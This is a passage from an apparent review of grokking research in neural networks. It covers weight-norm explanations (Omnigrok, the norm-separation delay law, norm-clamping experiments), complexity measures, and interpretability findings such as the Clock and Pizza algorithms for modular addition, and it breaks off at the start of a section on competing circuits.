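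In another experiment, they rescaled the last layer's weights and the features entering it to length 1, then divided the resulting logits by 0.25 so that none could exceed 4. On the division task, the network trained stably and still generalized late, so grokking occurred without slingshots. Slingshots are therefore at most one way to produce late generalization. The account also doesn't explain why the weights should settle on a general rule or why generalization takes longer with smaller training sets. Thilak and colleagues concluded that the most important factor may be keeping the weight norm from growing out of control.

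## Large weights that shrink slowly: the weight-norm account from October 2022

Four months after the slingshot paper, *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explained grokking mainly through the weight norm. In this account, a network that starts with large weights fits its training data almost at once but generalizes only when weight decay has reduced the norm to a middle range, and the grokking delay is the time this reduction takes.

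To see how the loss depends on the weight norm alone, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark trained networks at many fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the final training and test loss for each. Plotted against the norm, the training loss looks like an L. It is high when the weights are too small to fit the data, and flat and close to zero at all larger norms. The test loss looks like a U, with its lowest point in a middle range called the Goldilocks zone. They named this the LU mechanism. Above the Goldilocks zone, the training loss is close to zero but the test loss is high. The training loss has almost no gradient there, so weight decay causes most of the change in the weights.

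The first test of this account used a small network trained to imitate another random network from 100 examples. When its weights started at twice the usual size and had no weight decay, the network never generalized. With a small decay it generalized late, and with a larger decay it generalized sooner. When the weights started at half the usual size, it generalized quickly at every decay. With the larger starting weights, the number of steps needed to fit the training set did not depend on the decay, while the number needed to generalize was inversely proportional to it.

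### Producing grokking on images, text and molecules

If large starting weights cause the delay, enlarging them should produce grokking on ordinary tasks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark multiplied the initial weights by a constant and cut the training sets to a small fraction of their usual size.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Initial weights multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | recognize handwritten digits | 1,000 | 9 | test accuracy rises long after training accuracy |
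| IMDb | tell positive from negative film reviews | 1,000 | 6 | fits within 100 steps, starts to generalize at about 1,000 |
| QM9 | predict how easily an electric field distorts a molecule | 200 | 3 | test loss drops sharply at about step 10,000 |

None of the three tasks showed grokking at the standard starting size. Large initial weights can therefore produce a delay, but the effect was weaker than in arithmetic. On IMDb the improvement was gradual. The main MNIST runs used squared error as the loss; with cross-entropy, the researchers had to multiply the weights by 100, and test accuracy first settled at 30 to 40 percent before rising to about 75. With the full IMDb dataset, the training and test losses had similar shapes, so the mechanism could not operate. The molecule network had no weight decay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark inferred that some implicit pull towards better solutions must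 have replaced it, but did not identify one.

On arithmetic tasks, by contrast, networks grok from a standard initialization. *Omnigrok* argues that this happens because the weight norm a network needs depends on its embeddings. With disordered embeddings, a network adding numbers modulo p has to store about p² separate cases, which takes large weights. Once the embeddings are in order, it has only about p cases to distinguish, and smaller weights are enough. A norm that suits memorizing is therefore too large for generalizing. In a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113, the norm grew at first, peaked during overfitting, and fell below its initial value as the network generalized.

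The researchers then trained the same kind of transformer with its norm held at 0.8 times the initial value. Training and test accuracy rose together, and the delay almost disappeared. This is better evidence than the falling curve because they changed the norm and the delay changed with it. In a discussion under the LessWrong post *paper summary omnigrok grokking beyond algorithmic data*, one of the three researchers agreed that holding the norm fixed sounded too simple to be true for all tasks.

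The weight-norm account also explains what orders the embeddings once the decoder has memorized the table, which the earlier explanation by slowly formed embeddings left open. In the toy addition model, weight decay shrinks the decoder until it can barely fit the memorized answers. The training loss then starts to rise and its gradient returns, pushing towards larger weights and also towards more ordered embeddings, which can fit the same data with smaller weights. The network moves slowly along the boundary where gradient and decay nearly balance. With fewer training examples, the boundary has a different slope and the network takes longer to reach the general solution. Below a critical number of examples, the boundary no longer leads there. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark calculated this path by assuming that the decoder adapts instantly to each change and that the embeddings move in a straight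 line from random to ordered, so it only roughly approximates real training.

### How long the shrinking takes

When the training gradient is negligible, each step multiplies every weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay. After many steps,

norm = starting norm × exp(−learning rate × decay × steps),

and the time needed to reach a target norm is

steps = ln(starting norm ÷ target norm) ÷ (learning rate × decay).

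Suppose the norm has to shrink eightfold. The natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.08, so this takes about 2,080 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. At a decay of 0.1, it takes about 20,800. The starting norm matters much less than the decay because the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the shrinkage. Shrinking the norm sixty-fourfold takes only twice as long as shrinking it eightfold.

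Liu, Michaud and Tegmark tested the prediction that the time to generalize is inversely proportional to the weight decay. For the transformer on addition modulo 113, it held over roughly two orders of magnitude. On MNIST, it held for weight decays between about 0.1 and 1, but with very little decay the networks generalized sooner than predicted.

Grokking time can vary inversely with weight decay even when the weights aren't shrinking freely. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) describes networks that learned modular addition and multiplication together at a learning rate of 0.001. They grokked addition after about 13,300 steps at a decay of 1 and about 98,000 at 0.1, and never without decay. In 13,300 steps, a decay of 1 acting alone would shrink the weights by a factor of about 600,000, and a network with weights that small could not give confident answers. So the gradient must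 have been counteracting the decay for most of that time. The simple formula describes the free shrinkage after memorization, but most of the delay in these runs must have come from the slow change in the weights when the gradient and decay were nearly balanced.

### The norm-separation delay law

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned the calculation into a theorem. It applies to training with weight decay, when the memorizing solution has a larger norm than the general one and the network behaves almost linearly near the memorizing solution. Under these conditions,

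grokking delay ≈ constant × ln(V at memorization ÷ V after grokking) ÷ contraction rate,

where V is the squared weight norm. The theorem leaves the constant open, so the experiments have to show how well the formula predicts actual delays.

Truong and colleagues made 293 training runs, 258 of them on modular addition with a one-layer transformer. For weight decays between 0.1 and 1, grokking time was nearly linear in 1/decay (R² = 0.97). Across seven moduli, the correlation between predicted and measured delays was 0.91. For 60 runs on addition modulo 97, ten of them from an earlier experiment, they predicted the delay from the weight norm at the moment of memorization. These predictions were off by 35 percent on average and were nearly always too long. On sparse parity, where the norm grew after the network had fitted the data, all 15 runs generalized without a delay, as the theory requires.

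Too much weight decay prevented grokking. Only three runs in ten grokked at a decay of 2, and none did at 5. None grokked at 0.01 either, but those runs may have been too short. They lasted 15,000 steps, and at that decay the weight norm would take about 110,000 steps to fall even to a third of its initial value.

Truong and colleagues fitted a contraction rate of 0.0014 per step to the squared weight norm. The learning rate times the decay is 0.001, but a squared quantity shrinks twice as fast as the quantity itself, so decay alone would give 0.002. The squared norm fell more slowly than that, which suggests that the gradient was partly counteracting the decay. They compared their rate with 0.001 instead, and so wrongly concluded that AdamW strengthens the decay by about 40 percent.

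The delays that Truong and colleagues list as predictions correspond to the rate of 0.002, so they are the same as those from the *Omnigrok* formula. For addition modulo 97, V fell from 4,297 to 307. The formula gives about 1,320 steps, and the measured delay was 950. For multiplication modulo 97, V fell from 9,622 to 394. The formula gives about 1,600 steps, but the measured delay was 3,320. They attribute the longer delay in multiplication to the larger norm ratio, but the logarithm of that ratio is only about a fifth larger than for addition, while the delay is more than three times as long.

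The formula also underestimates the effect of the learning rate. Cutting the rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 should have made grokking take ten times as long, but the average time rose from 1,760 steps to about 100,000, or 57 times as long. The formula therefore estimates grokking time fairly well for addition at the usual settings but poorly for several similar cases.

### Grokking while the norm rises

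Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, challenged the idea that the norm has to fall at all. He repeated the MNIST experiment with 1,000 images and initial weights eight times the usual size. He kept a weight decay of 0.01 but added a term to the loss that rewards large weights, in effect a negative weight decay:

new loss = old loss − δ × sum of squared weights.

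With δ set to 0.0000000002, the network still grokked while its norm kept rising. A coefficient this small can have an effect because Adam scales up small gradients. At Adam's usual epsilon, once the ordinary gradient has vanished, the added term increases a weight's magnitude about four times as strongly as weight decay reduces it.

Golechha concluded that weight norms do not cause grokking. His run supports a narrower claim, that a network can generalize late without its weight norm falling. The run involved one task and used a coefficient he found by manual search. Even if grokking doesn't require the norm to fall, the norm may still affect when grokking happens.

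Golechha proposed three other quantities to track: the share of nearly inactive neurons, an entropy of the absolute weights, and the change in the network's output when a random 10 percent of a layer's weights are set to zero. The entropy dropped sharply at generalization whether the norm was rising or falling. He did not test whether changing any of the three directly affected the delay, so the evidence for them is correlational, like the evidence from the falling norm.

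### Two networks with the same norm

In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023), Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo asked whether a small weight norm is enough for fast generalization. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalized, deleted the 60 percent of weights with the smallest absolute values, and reset the others to their original random values. They called this sparse network a "grokked ticket". When they trained it again, it generalized almost as soon as it fitted the training data.

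Deleting weights also lowers the norm, so the researchers compared the ticket with full networks whose starting weights they had scaled down to the same norm. Those networks generalized much later. Other sparse networks, pruned before any training, did no better than the original. The choice of connections therefore mattered more than the starting norm or the number of weights. However, the researchers chose those connections using a network that had already solved the task, so the ticket began with information about the solution. The experiment doesn't explain how a network finds those connections.

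In a further test, they started from a network that had memorized the table and let an algorithm choose which weights to delete, leaving the rest unchanged. Average test accuracy reached 92 percent. Generalization therefore does not require every weight to shrink gradually, but the deletions would again have lowered the total norm. In the main experiment, the ticket and the full networks also converged to about the same norm while generalizing, which fits a Goldilocks zone.

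### Holding the norm in place

Minegishi and colleagues had matched only the starting norm, and training can quickly undo that. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, kept the norm constant instead. They trained a two-layer network without normalization on 40 percent of the addition table modulo 59, with a weight decay of 1. Without intervention, such networks grokked when the norm had fallen to about 54.6. In other runs, they waited until the network had memorized the training set, then rescaled its weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value.

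| Norm held at | Compared with the norm at which free networks grokked | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 15% lower | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | the same | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 15% higher | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 30% higher | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so they didn't have to reach a threshold. But each 10 percent increase in the norm roughly doubled the time to grok, up to a norm about 25 percent above the free value. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened that time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. When the researchers rescaled the weights just once and then let training run freely, the time to grok stayed within about 15 percent of normal. This helps explain why Minegishi and colleagues gained so little by scaling down the starting weights.

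The norm did not shrink in these runs, so shrinking cannot be what makes a memorizing network generalize. The relative sizes and signs of the weights must have changed instead, and the norm affected how fast they changed. One likely reason is that smaller weights produce smaller logits, which keep the cross-entropy loss further from zero and leave a larger gradient to reorganize the network. Truong and colleagues did not derive the exponential increase from theory.

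No single norm controlled the grokking time in a transformer with layer normalization, a common feature that rescales the signals inside the network so that the size of earlier weights hardly affects the output. Without layer normalization, the norm mattered even more than in the two-layer network. Raising it from 15 percent below the free value to 15 percent above lengthened the median grokking time from 718 to about 74,000 steps. On sparse parity, holding the norm high had the same effect as using less weight decay, so the experiment did not show that the norm had a separate effect.

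### The norm as a stand-in for complexity

A possible reply to the counterexamples is that the complexity of the solution falls during grokking, and the norm is only a rough measure of that complexity. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) stated the general version in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*. If complicated solutions with low training error are easy to reach from the starting point and simple ones are not, training finds a complicated solution first. If a path leads from there to a simple solution without the total loss ever rising, a penalty on complexity slowly moves the model along it. Test performance then improves late if simple solutions generalize better.

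This argument does not require a neural network. Miller and colleagues also found grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict the value at a new point from its similarity to the training points. In one experiment, a Gaussian process with two adjustable settings learned a sine wave. It grokked when it started with low error and high complexity, but not when it started with high error and low complexity, or with both low. The loss landscape was more complicated than a round Goldilocks zone. In classification tasks, grokking disappeared when the researchers removed the complexity term from the loss.

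Miller and colleagues also lengthened the delay by adding irrelevant random bits to a neural network's input. The delay seemed to grow exponentially with the number of bits. This fits their argument, because irrelevant inputs create many more ways to fit the training set with a complicated rule, while the simple rule ignores them. But they concede that their complexity measure for Gaussian-process classification is hard to compare over time, because training also changes the baseline for that measure. They present their mechanism as one route to grokking among others.

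Two of the *Omnigrok* researchers, Liu and Tegmark, also moved on to another measure. In 2023, they and Ziqian Zhong introduced the linear mapping number, which extends the idea of counting the regions in which a network acts as a linear function. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) reports that this number, unlike the norm, tracks the compression that accompanies grokking in modular arithmetic, permutations and the logical operation XOR. The norm is least informative in networks that grok without weight decay, because there it can keep rising throughout, as *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) found on modular arithmetic. It also rose continuously in the runs without decay in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), although the networks first grokked and later lost test accuracy.

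*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) explains why the weight norm can mislead. The information a weight can hold depends on its range and precision. A weight between 0 and 1 with steps of 0.001 can take about 1,000 values, so it can hold roughly 10 bits. Halving its range removes one bit. Weight decay limits the range but not the precision, so a network can still store a memorized table in the fine detail of small weights.

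DeMoss and colleagues base their own measure on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. This length is much shorter for a million 1s in a row than for a million random digits. No program can calculate it in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. Compressing a network directly works badly because its weights contain a lot of random detail left over from initialization and training. They therefore simplify the weights as far as they can without changing the training loss by more than a set amount, and then compress the result. The compressed files are 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by simpler methods.

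When networks were trained on modular arithmetic with a regularizer designed to reduce complexity, their compressed size rose as they memorized and fell as they generalized. The regularizer adds random noise to the weights, which destroys details finer than the noise, and penalizes weight matrices that spread information over many independent directions. Without regularization, the compressed size rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalized.

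The compressed size describes the change from a table to a rule better than the norm does, but it doesn't cause that change, because it is only a number calculated from the weights. The regularizer does change the weights, and the comparison shows that it helped. But it also alters training in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate complexity as the cause. Every unregularized network in the comparison failed to generalize, so we can't tell from it whether the compressed size also falls in networks that grok without weight decay.

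## The trigonometric algorithm found inside trained networks, 2022 to 2023

A network's weight norm or compressed size describes how large or complicated it is, but not what it computes. In August 2022, two months before *Omnigrok*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) published a post titled *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. They examined the weights of a small transformer that had grokked modular addition and worked out the algorithm it used. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability. In January 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues published an expanded version of the post as *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

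The main network had one layer and learned addition modulo 113 from 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It trained with AdamW at a weight decay of 1, and each epoch was a single step on the whole training set. It fitted the training set early and generalized after about 10,000 epochs. By then it was turning each number into an angle and adding the angles.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

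On a clock face with p hours, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/p. Adding b turns the hand further by b's own angle. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, just as modular arithmetic wraps around at p. The hand can also move k hours instead of one each time the number goes up by one. This k is the frequency, and the angle for a becomes wa, where w = 2πk/p.

The network's calculation has four steps:

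1. The embeddings turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and do the same for b.
2. The middle of the network multiplies these values and combines them into
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the logit
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. The network adds up these logits over a few frequencies.

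Only step 2 is difficult for a network, because it requires multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. The other steps multiply by fixed weights and add. The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, as it is for the correct answer.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7. The sum is 8, so the answer is 1.

| Possible answer c | Logit from frequency 1 | Logit from frequency 2 | Both together |
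|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer, 1, scores 0.38 higher than the next-best answers, 0 and 2. Adding frequency 2 increases the margin to 1.60, because its clock places 0 and 2 much further from 1.

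Combining frequencies matters more with larger moduli. Modulo 113, any single frequency scores the right answer only about 0.0015 above the closest wrong one. At frequency 14, for example, a wrong answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total across the two frequencies is far below the right answer's.

### Evidence that the network uses it

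A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves, which makes periodic weights easy to detect. For 113 numbers there are 56 possible frequencies. Random embeddings would contain all of them in similar amounts, but the trained network's embeddings contained only six in appreciable amounts, and the later layers used only five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Of the 512 neurons in the hidden layer, 433 each closely followed a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five cosines from step 3 accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the logits.

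Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the calculation to test whether the network depends on these waves, which a close fit alone doesn't prove. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent, so what they removed was mostly noise. When they blocked the ten directions through which the hidden layer passes the key sines and cosines to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73).

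Four more networks, trained from other random seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks. The researchers also varied the amount of data, the number of layers and the modulus, and the networks that generalized with weight decay still used this algorithm. The fit was poorer for networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay.

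### Progress during the plateau

Knowing the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back through the training run and look for it at earlier stages. They defined two progress measures:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the key frequencies in the logits and deletes the rest. It falls when the trigonometric circuit, the part of the network that carries out the algorithm, becomes good enough to give the right answers by itself.
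- **Excluded loss** deletes the key frequencies and keeps the rest, and uses only the training examples. A memorized table should be spread over all frequencies and lose little from the deletion. Excluded loss therefore rises when the network starts to calculate answers that it had previously memorized.

These measures divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
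|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | high and flat | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network still answers the training examples correctly, but it gets the answers increasingly by calculation. The sum of squared weights falls at the same time. The circuit is largely complete by the cleanup phase, but the test loss drops only during that phase, when weight decay removes the rest of the memorized table and the weights shrink sharply. Until then, the memorized part adds arbitrary amounts to the logits of unseen pairs, which hides the circuit's effect on the test results. With only the key frequencies kept, accuracy improved earlier than it did for the full network.

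This is stronger evidence against random search than the parity experiments, most of which had no fixed training set to memorize. Here the network kept making steady progress towards the rule after it had fitted its training data. Some evidence also suggests that this progress starts from something present at initialization. In the comments on the post, Nanda cited Eric Michaud's observation that the untrained embeddings already looked somewhat circular when plotted along the two directions that later hold the circle.

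Both measures depend on knowing which frequencies the network will end up using. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues avoided having to know the frequencies in advance by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest, which gave similar curves. This method still requires knowing that the solution will consist of waves.

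### Why it explains the jump better than the delay

Three further tasks show that a sudden improvement doesn't require memorization. In one, a transformer added five-digit numbers and received new random examples at every step. Pairs of numbers almost never repeated, so training and test loss were the same and there was no delay between them. The loss still fell in several sudden drops as the network learned the different digits of the answer. When the researchers limited the same kind of network to 700 examples, the delay appeared and the network grokked. The other two tasks, which involved finding patterns in sequences, gave the same result with 512 examples.

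Nanda and Lieberum speculate that the drops are sudden because a circuit has several parts that are of little use without each other. At first, improving one part barely lowers the loss, so its gradient is weak. As the other parts improve, the gradient on each part grows and learning accelerates. They also speculate that cleanup contributes to the sudden drop in a network that has memorized its data. Once the circuit can produce the right answers, the memorized table no longer lowers the loss much, and weight decay removes it. The hidden progress isn't perfectly smooth, since the restricted loss bends when the test loss begins to drop. Nanda and colleagues conceded that they could not predict when the jump would come.

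The explanation of the delay relies on weight decay. Memorizing takes more weight as the training set grows, but the trigonometric rule takes the same amount regardless of the number of examples. With enough data, the rule therefore needs less weight than memorizing, although the network finds it later because the rule's parts have to fit together. An experiment without weight decay supports this explanation, because the network never generalized and the excluded loss did not rise, so the circuit did not begin to form. Dropout could replace weight decay, and at two of three settings it led to grokking with every seed, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never led to grokking.

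This explains which solution a network should end up with, but not why the change takes 8,000 epochs rather than 800. All five networks had memorized their training sets by about epoch 1,400, yet they formed their circuits and removed their memorized tables at different times. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on the post that while the circuit is weak, strengthening it requires larger weights and weakening the memorized table raises the training loss, so it is unclear why training would do either. Nanda replied that the network probably does both at once, as the rising excluded loss suggests, but that he had not investigated this enough to be confident. A year later, Varma and colleagues precisely compared the weight each solution needs in their theory of circuit efficiency.

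The delay also appeared only in a narrow range of settings. Modulo 113, networks trained on 10 or 20 percent of the table didn't generalize within 40,000 epochs, those trained on 30 to 50 percent grokked, and those trained on 60 percent or more generalized at once. Modulo 53, networks generalized only after the researchers raised weight decay to 5. Modulo 401, no setting the researchers tried produced grokking.

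In a later review of the post, Nanda called grokking "a fragile and transitionary state" and wrote that people often overrate the work, treating grokking as a key to how language models learn and underestimating how much harder real models are to interpret. The techniques were also very specific to modular addition. Nanda remained proud of the project mainly because it showed that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network.

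### The same waves without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking without some form of regularization. In the same month, Gromov (2023) reported in *Grokking modular arithmetic* that a simpler network grokked without any. The network had one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, and it was trained with squared error loss and plain gradient descent on about half the table modulo 97. Each hidden neuron squared its input, which made the network simple enough that Gromov could write down weights that solve the task.

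In this solution, a hidden neuron with frequency k computes

(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))²,

where φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed shifts. Expanding the square gives a product of the two cosines, and that product contains the term cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂). So the squaring does the multiplication that step 2 of the transformer's algorithm needs. The neuron's output weight for answer c is cos(wc + φ₃). If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the shifts cancel in one term and leave cos(w(a + b − c)). All the other terms keep shifts that differ at random from neuron to neuron, so they nearly cancel when the network adds up many neurons.

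Trained networks came close to this solution. Their hidden weights were periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. Doshi, He and colleagues extended the formula to sums of more than two numbers in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024). They trained a network to add four numbers modulo 11, and it grokked and had similar periodic weights.

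The formula covers any task that first transforms the two inputs separately and then adds the results, such as a² + b². It does not cover x³ + xy² + y, the operation on which Power and colleagues never saw generalization. Gromov's network also failed on it, reaching at most 1 percent test accuracy after training on 90 percent of the table. But the network did learn multiplication, even though Gromov had no formula for it either.

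Gromov's result is difficult to reconcile with cleanup by weight decay, because the network was trained without weight decay and its weight norms began to grow rather than shrink when it started to generalize. Gromov suspected that the basic explanation "must be quite banal" and that, at some point, learning the right features becomes the only way to lower the training loss further. This would explain why the network kept changing, since its squared error was still falling slowly. It doesn't explain why this point comes so late, and Gromov left open why generalization is so abrupt.

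Gromov also proposed a progress measure that does not depend on the final frequencies. It measures how strongly each neuron's weights concentrate on a few waves. In a run with AdamW, it rose from the start of training and began to rise faster when test accuracy improved. So the gradual build-up of waves doesn't depend on the transformer or on the two loss measures.

### Clocks and pizzas

A network that represents numbers as points on a circle can add them in more than one way, so the representation alone does not identify the algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza* and found a second algorithm, which they named the Pizza. They named the algorithm described by Nanda and colleagues the Clock.

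The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between a and b on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the direction of the midpoint gives the answer. This requires no multiplication of the inputs. It needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons (these pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero). The drawback is that the midpoint moves towards the centre when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, which makes its direction hard to read. The logit is

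|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

the Clock's logit times a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all have the answer 1. With frequency 1, the Clock gives that answer a lead of 0.38 in all three cases. The Pizza gives it leads of 0.38, 0.23 and 0.08. Networks make up for the weak cases by combining several circles, since a pair on opposite sides of one circle need not be on opposite sides of another.

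Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza algorithm in a transformer with fixed attention. Attention mixes information from different positions in the input. The proportions normally depend on the input, which lets attention multiply, but in this network they were constant. After the researchers isolated single circles in the embeddings, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the logits, while the Clock formula explained 75 percent. As they gradually moved from fixed to normal attention, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched closer to normal attention.

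Many networks fell into neither group. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, and the share was 6 to 12 percent for those with two to four layers. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complex curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks used for later study. Their criterion for a circle was strict, so some of the rejected networks may have used imperfect circles. Still, the three phases were observed in networks that used the Clock, and the excluded loss would need a new definition for a network that doesn't use waves.

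### Rearrangements and cosets

A group is a set with an operation that combines two members into a third and can always be undone. Addition modulo p is one example, and the rearrangements of five objects are another. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks learn all groups by a generalized Clock. The network represents each member by a matrix instead of a rotation, and combines two members by multiplying their matrices. This algorithm accounted for 95 to 98 percent of the variance in the logits for addition modulo 113, but only 59 percent in a network trained on the rearrangements of five objects.

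In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and concluded instead that the networks used cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. Modulo 6, for example, the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} each contain the numbers that leave the same remainder after division by 3. By the end of 2023, researchers had described several algorithms for modular addition and two competing ones for rearrangements.

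McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are all versions of one method, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and 13 determine a number modulo 91. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10, the only one in both cosets. A prime such as 113 has no useful cosets, but a neuron with one frequency responds to numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. McCracken and colleagues call these numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and a few frequencies together leave only one.

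They also proved that if a network picks its frequencies at random, the number it needs for a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula gives at least a 50% chance that four random frequencies produce a lead above 0.4, while a single frequency produces a lead of 0.0015. This agrees with the three to five frequencies in the transformers of Nanda and colleagues.

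Gromov's network, however, uses every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer makes such networks use only a few, but they do not know why. To test the theory, they replaced neurons in trained networks with fitted sine waves, and test accuracy mostly stayed at 100 percent. Deeper layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula.

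Their theory settles part of the dispute by describing what the neurons in Clock and Pizza networks have in common. Those networks still calculate their logits differently, as Zhong and colleagues showed. For groups other than modular addition, the theory relies on Stander and colleagues' result for permutations and is otherwise a conjecture.

### Why training selects waves

None of these studies of trained networks explains why gradient descent should arrive at sines and cosines. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues offered a reason in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023). The margin is the smallest lead that the correct logit has over any other logit on any example, for a given size of the weights. A larger lead keeps lowering the cross-entropy loss, so if weight decay limits the size of the weights, they have to give a large lead for their size.

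They proved a theorem about modular addition that, as *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates it, applies to networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons that square their inputs. If such a network has the largest possible margin on the full addition table, each neuron's weights are cosines of a single frequency, their phase shifts obey Gromov's rule φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

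The modulo 7 example shows why every frequency occurs. Suppose the network has a fixed total amplitude to divide among its cosines. If it all goes to one frequency, the smallest lead is 0.38. If it is split equally between frequencies 1 and 2, the smallest lead is 0.80. If it is split equally among all three frequencies, every lead is exactly 7/6, or about 1.17. No division can raise the smallest lead above 7/6, because for each frequency the leads over the six wrong answers average 7/6.

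The theorem explains why waves are a good solution, but it doesn't cover several observed cases. The transformers of Nanda and colleagues used only a handful of frequencies. Gromov's networks found cosines with squared error, which doesn't favor ever larger margins, so margin can't be the only reason for them. The theorem also assumes the complete table, while a network that groks has seen only part of it. Because the theorem compares finished networks, it doesn't explain how a network that has memorized its examples comes to use waves, or how long that takes.

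## Competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits: the efficiency account of September 2023

In 2023, three groups described the change from memorizing to generalizing as a competition between two mechanisms inside one network. Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the idea furthest. They predicted two kinds of behavior they had not seen reported, then found both.

### Patterns that networks learn at different speeds

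Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, set out to connect grokking with double descent, in which test performance improves, gets worse as the network overfits, and then improves again. Double descent can occur as training continues or as networks get larger. In their explanation, a network learns three kinds of pattern:

- A heuristic takes little time to learn and generalizes well, but may cover only a few examples.
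- An overfitting pattern takes somewhat longer, covers the whole training set and generalizes badly.
- A slow pattern takes longest and generalizes well, and training eventually favours it.

A good heuristic produces the early improvement in double descent. If the heuristic is nearly useless and the slow pattern is perfect, the result is grokking. Davies and colleagues modelled each pattern's success on the training examples as an S-shaped curve over time. They could turn double descent into grokking by changing only how high the curves for the heuristic and the slow pattern rose.

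They also found that, early in training on Power and colleagues' division task, the network learns that zero divided by any number is zero. This heuristic lifts test accuracy slightly above chance. Accuracy on the other test equations then falls below chance, probably because memorized answers are misleading in this task. For example, 5 divided by 2 is 51 modulo 97, so 51 is the wrong answer for 5 divided by any other number.

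If making a network larger has the same effect as training it for longer, grokking should also appear as size increases. Davies and colleagues trained transformers of different widths on division for 400,000 steps. Training accuracy became perfect as width increased, but test accuracy caught up only in still wider networks. Davies and colleagues assume that training favours the slow pattern, without explaining why. The link to double descent doesn't explain it, because researchers don't fully understand the mechanism of double descent either, as *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) notes.

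### A few neurons that take over

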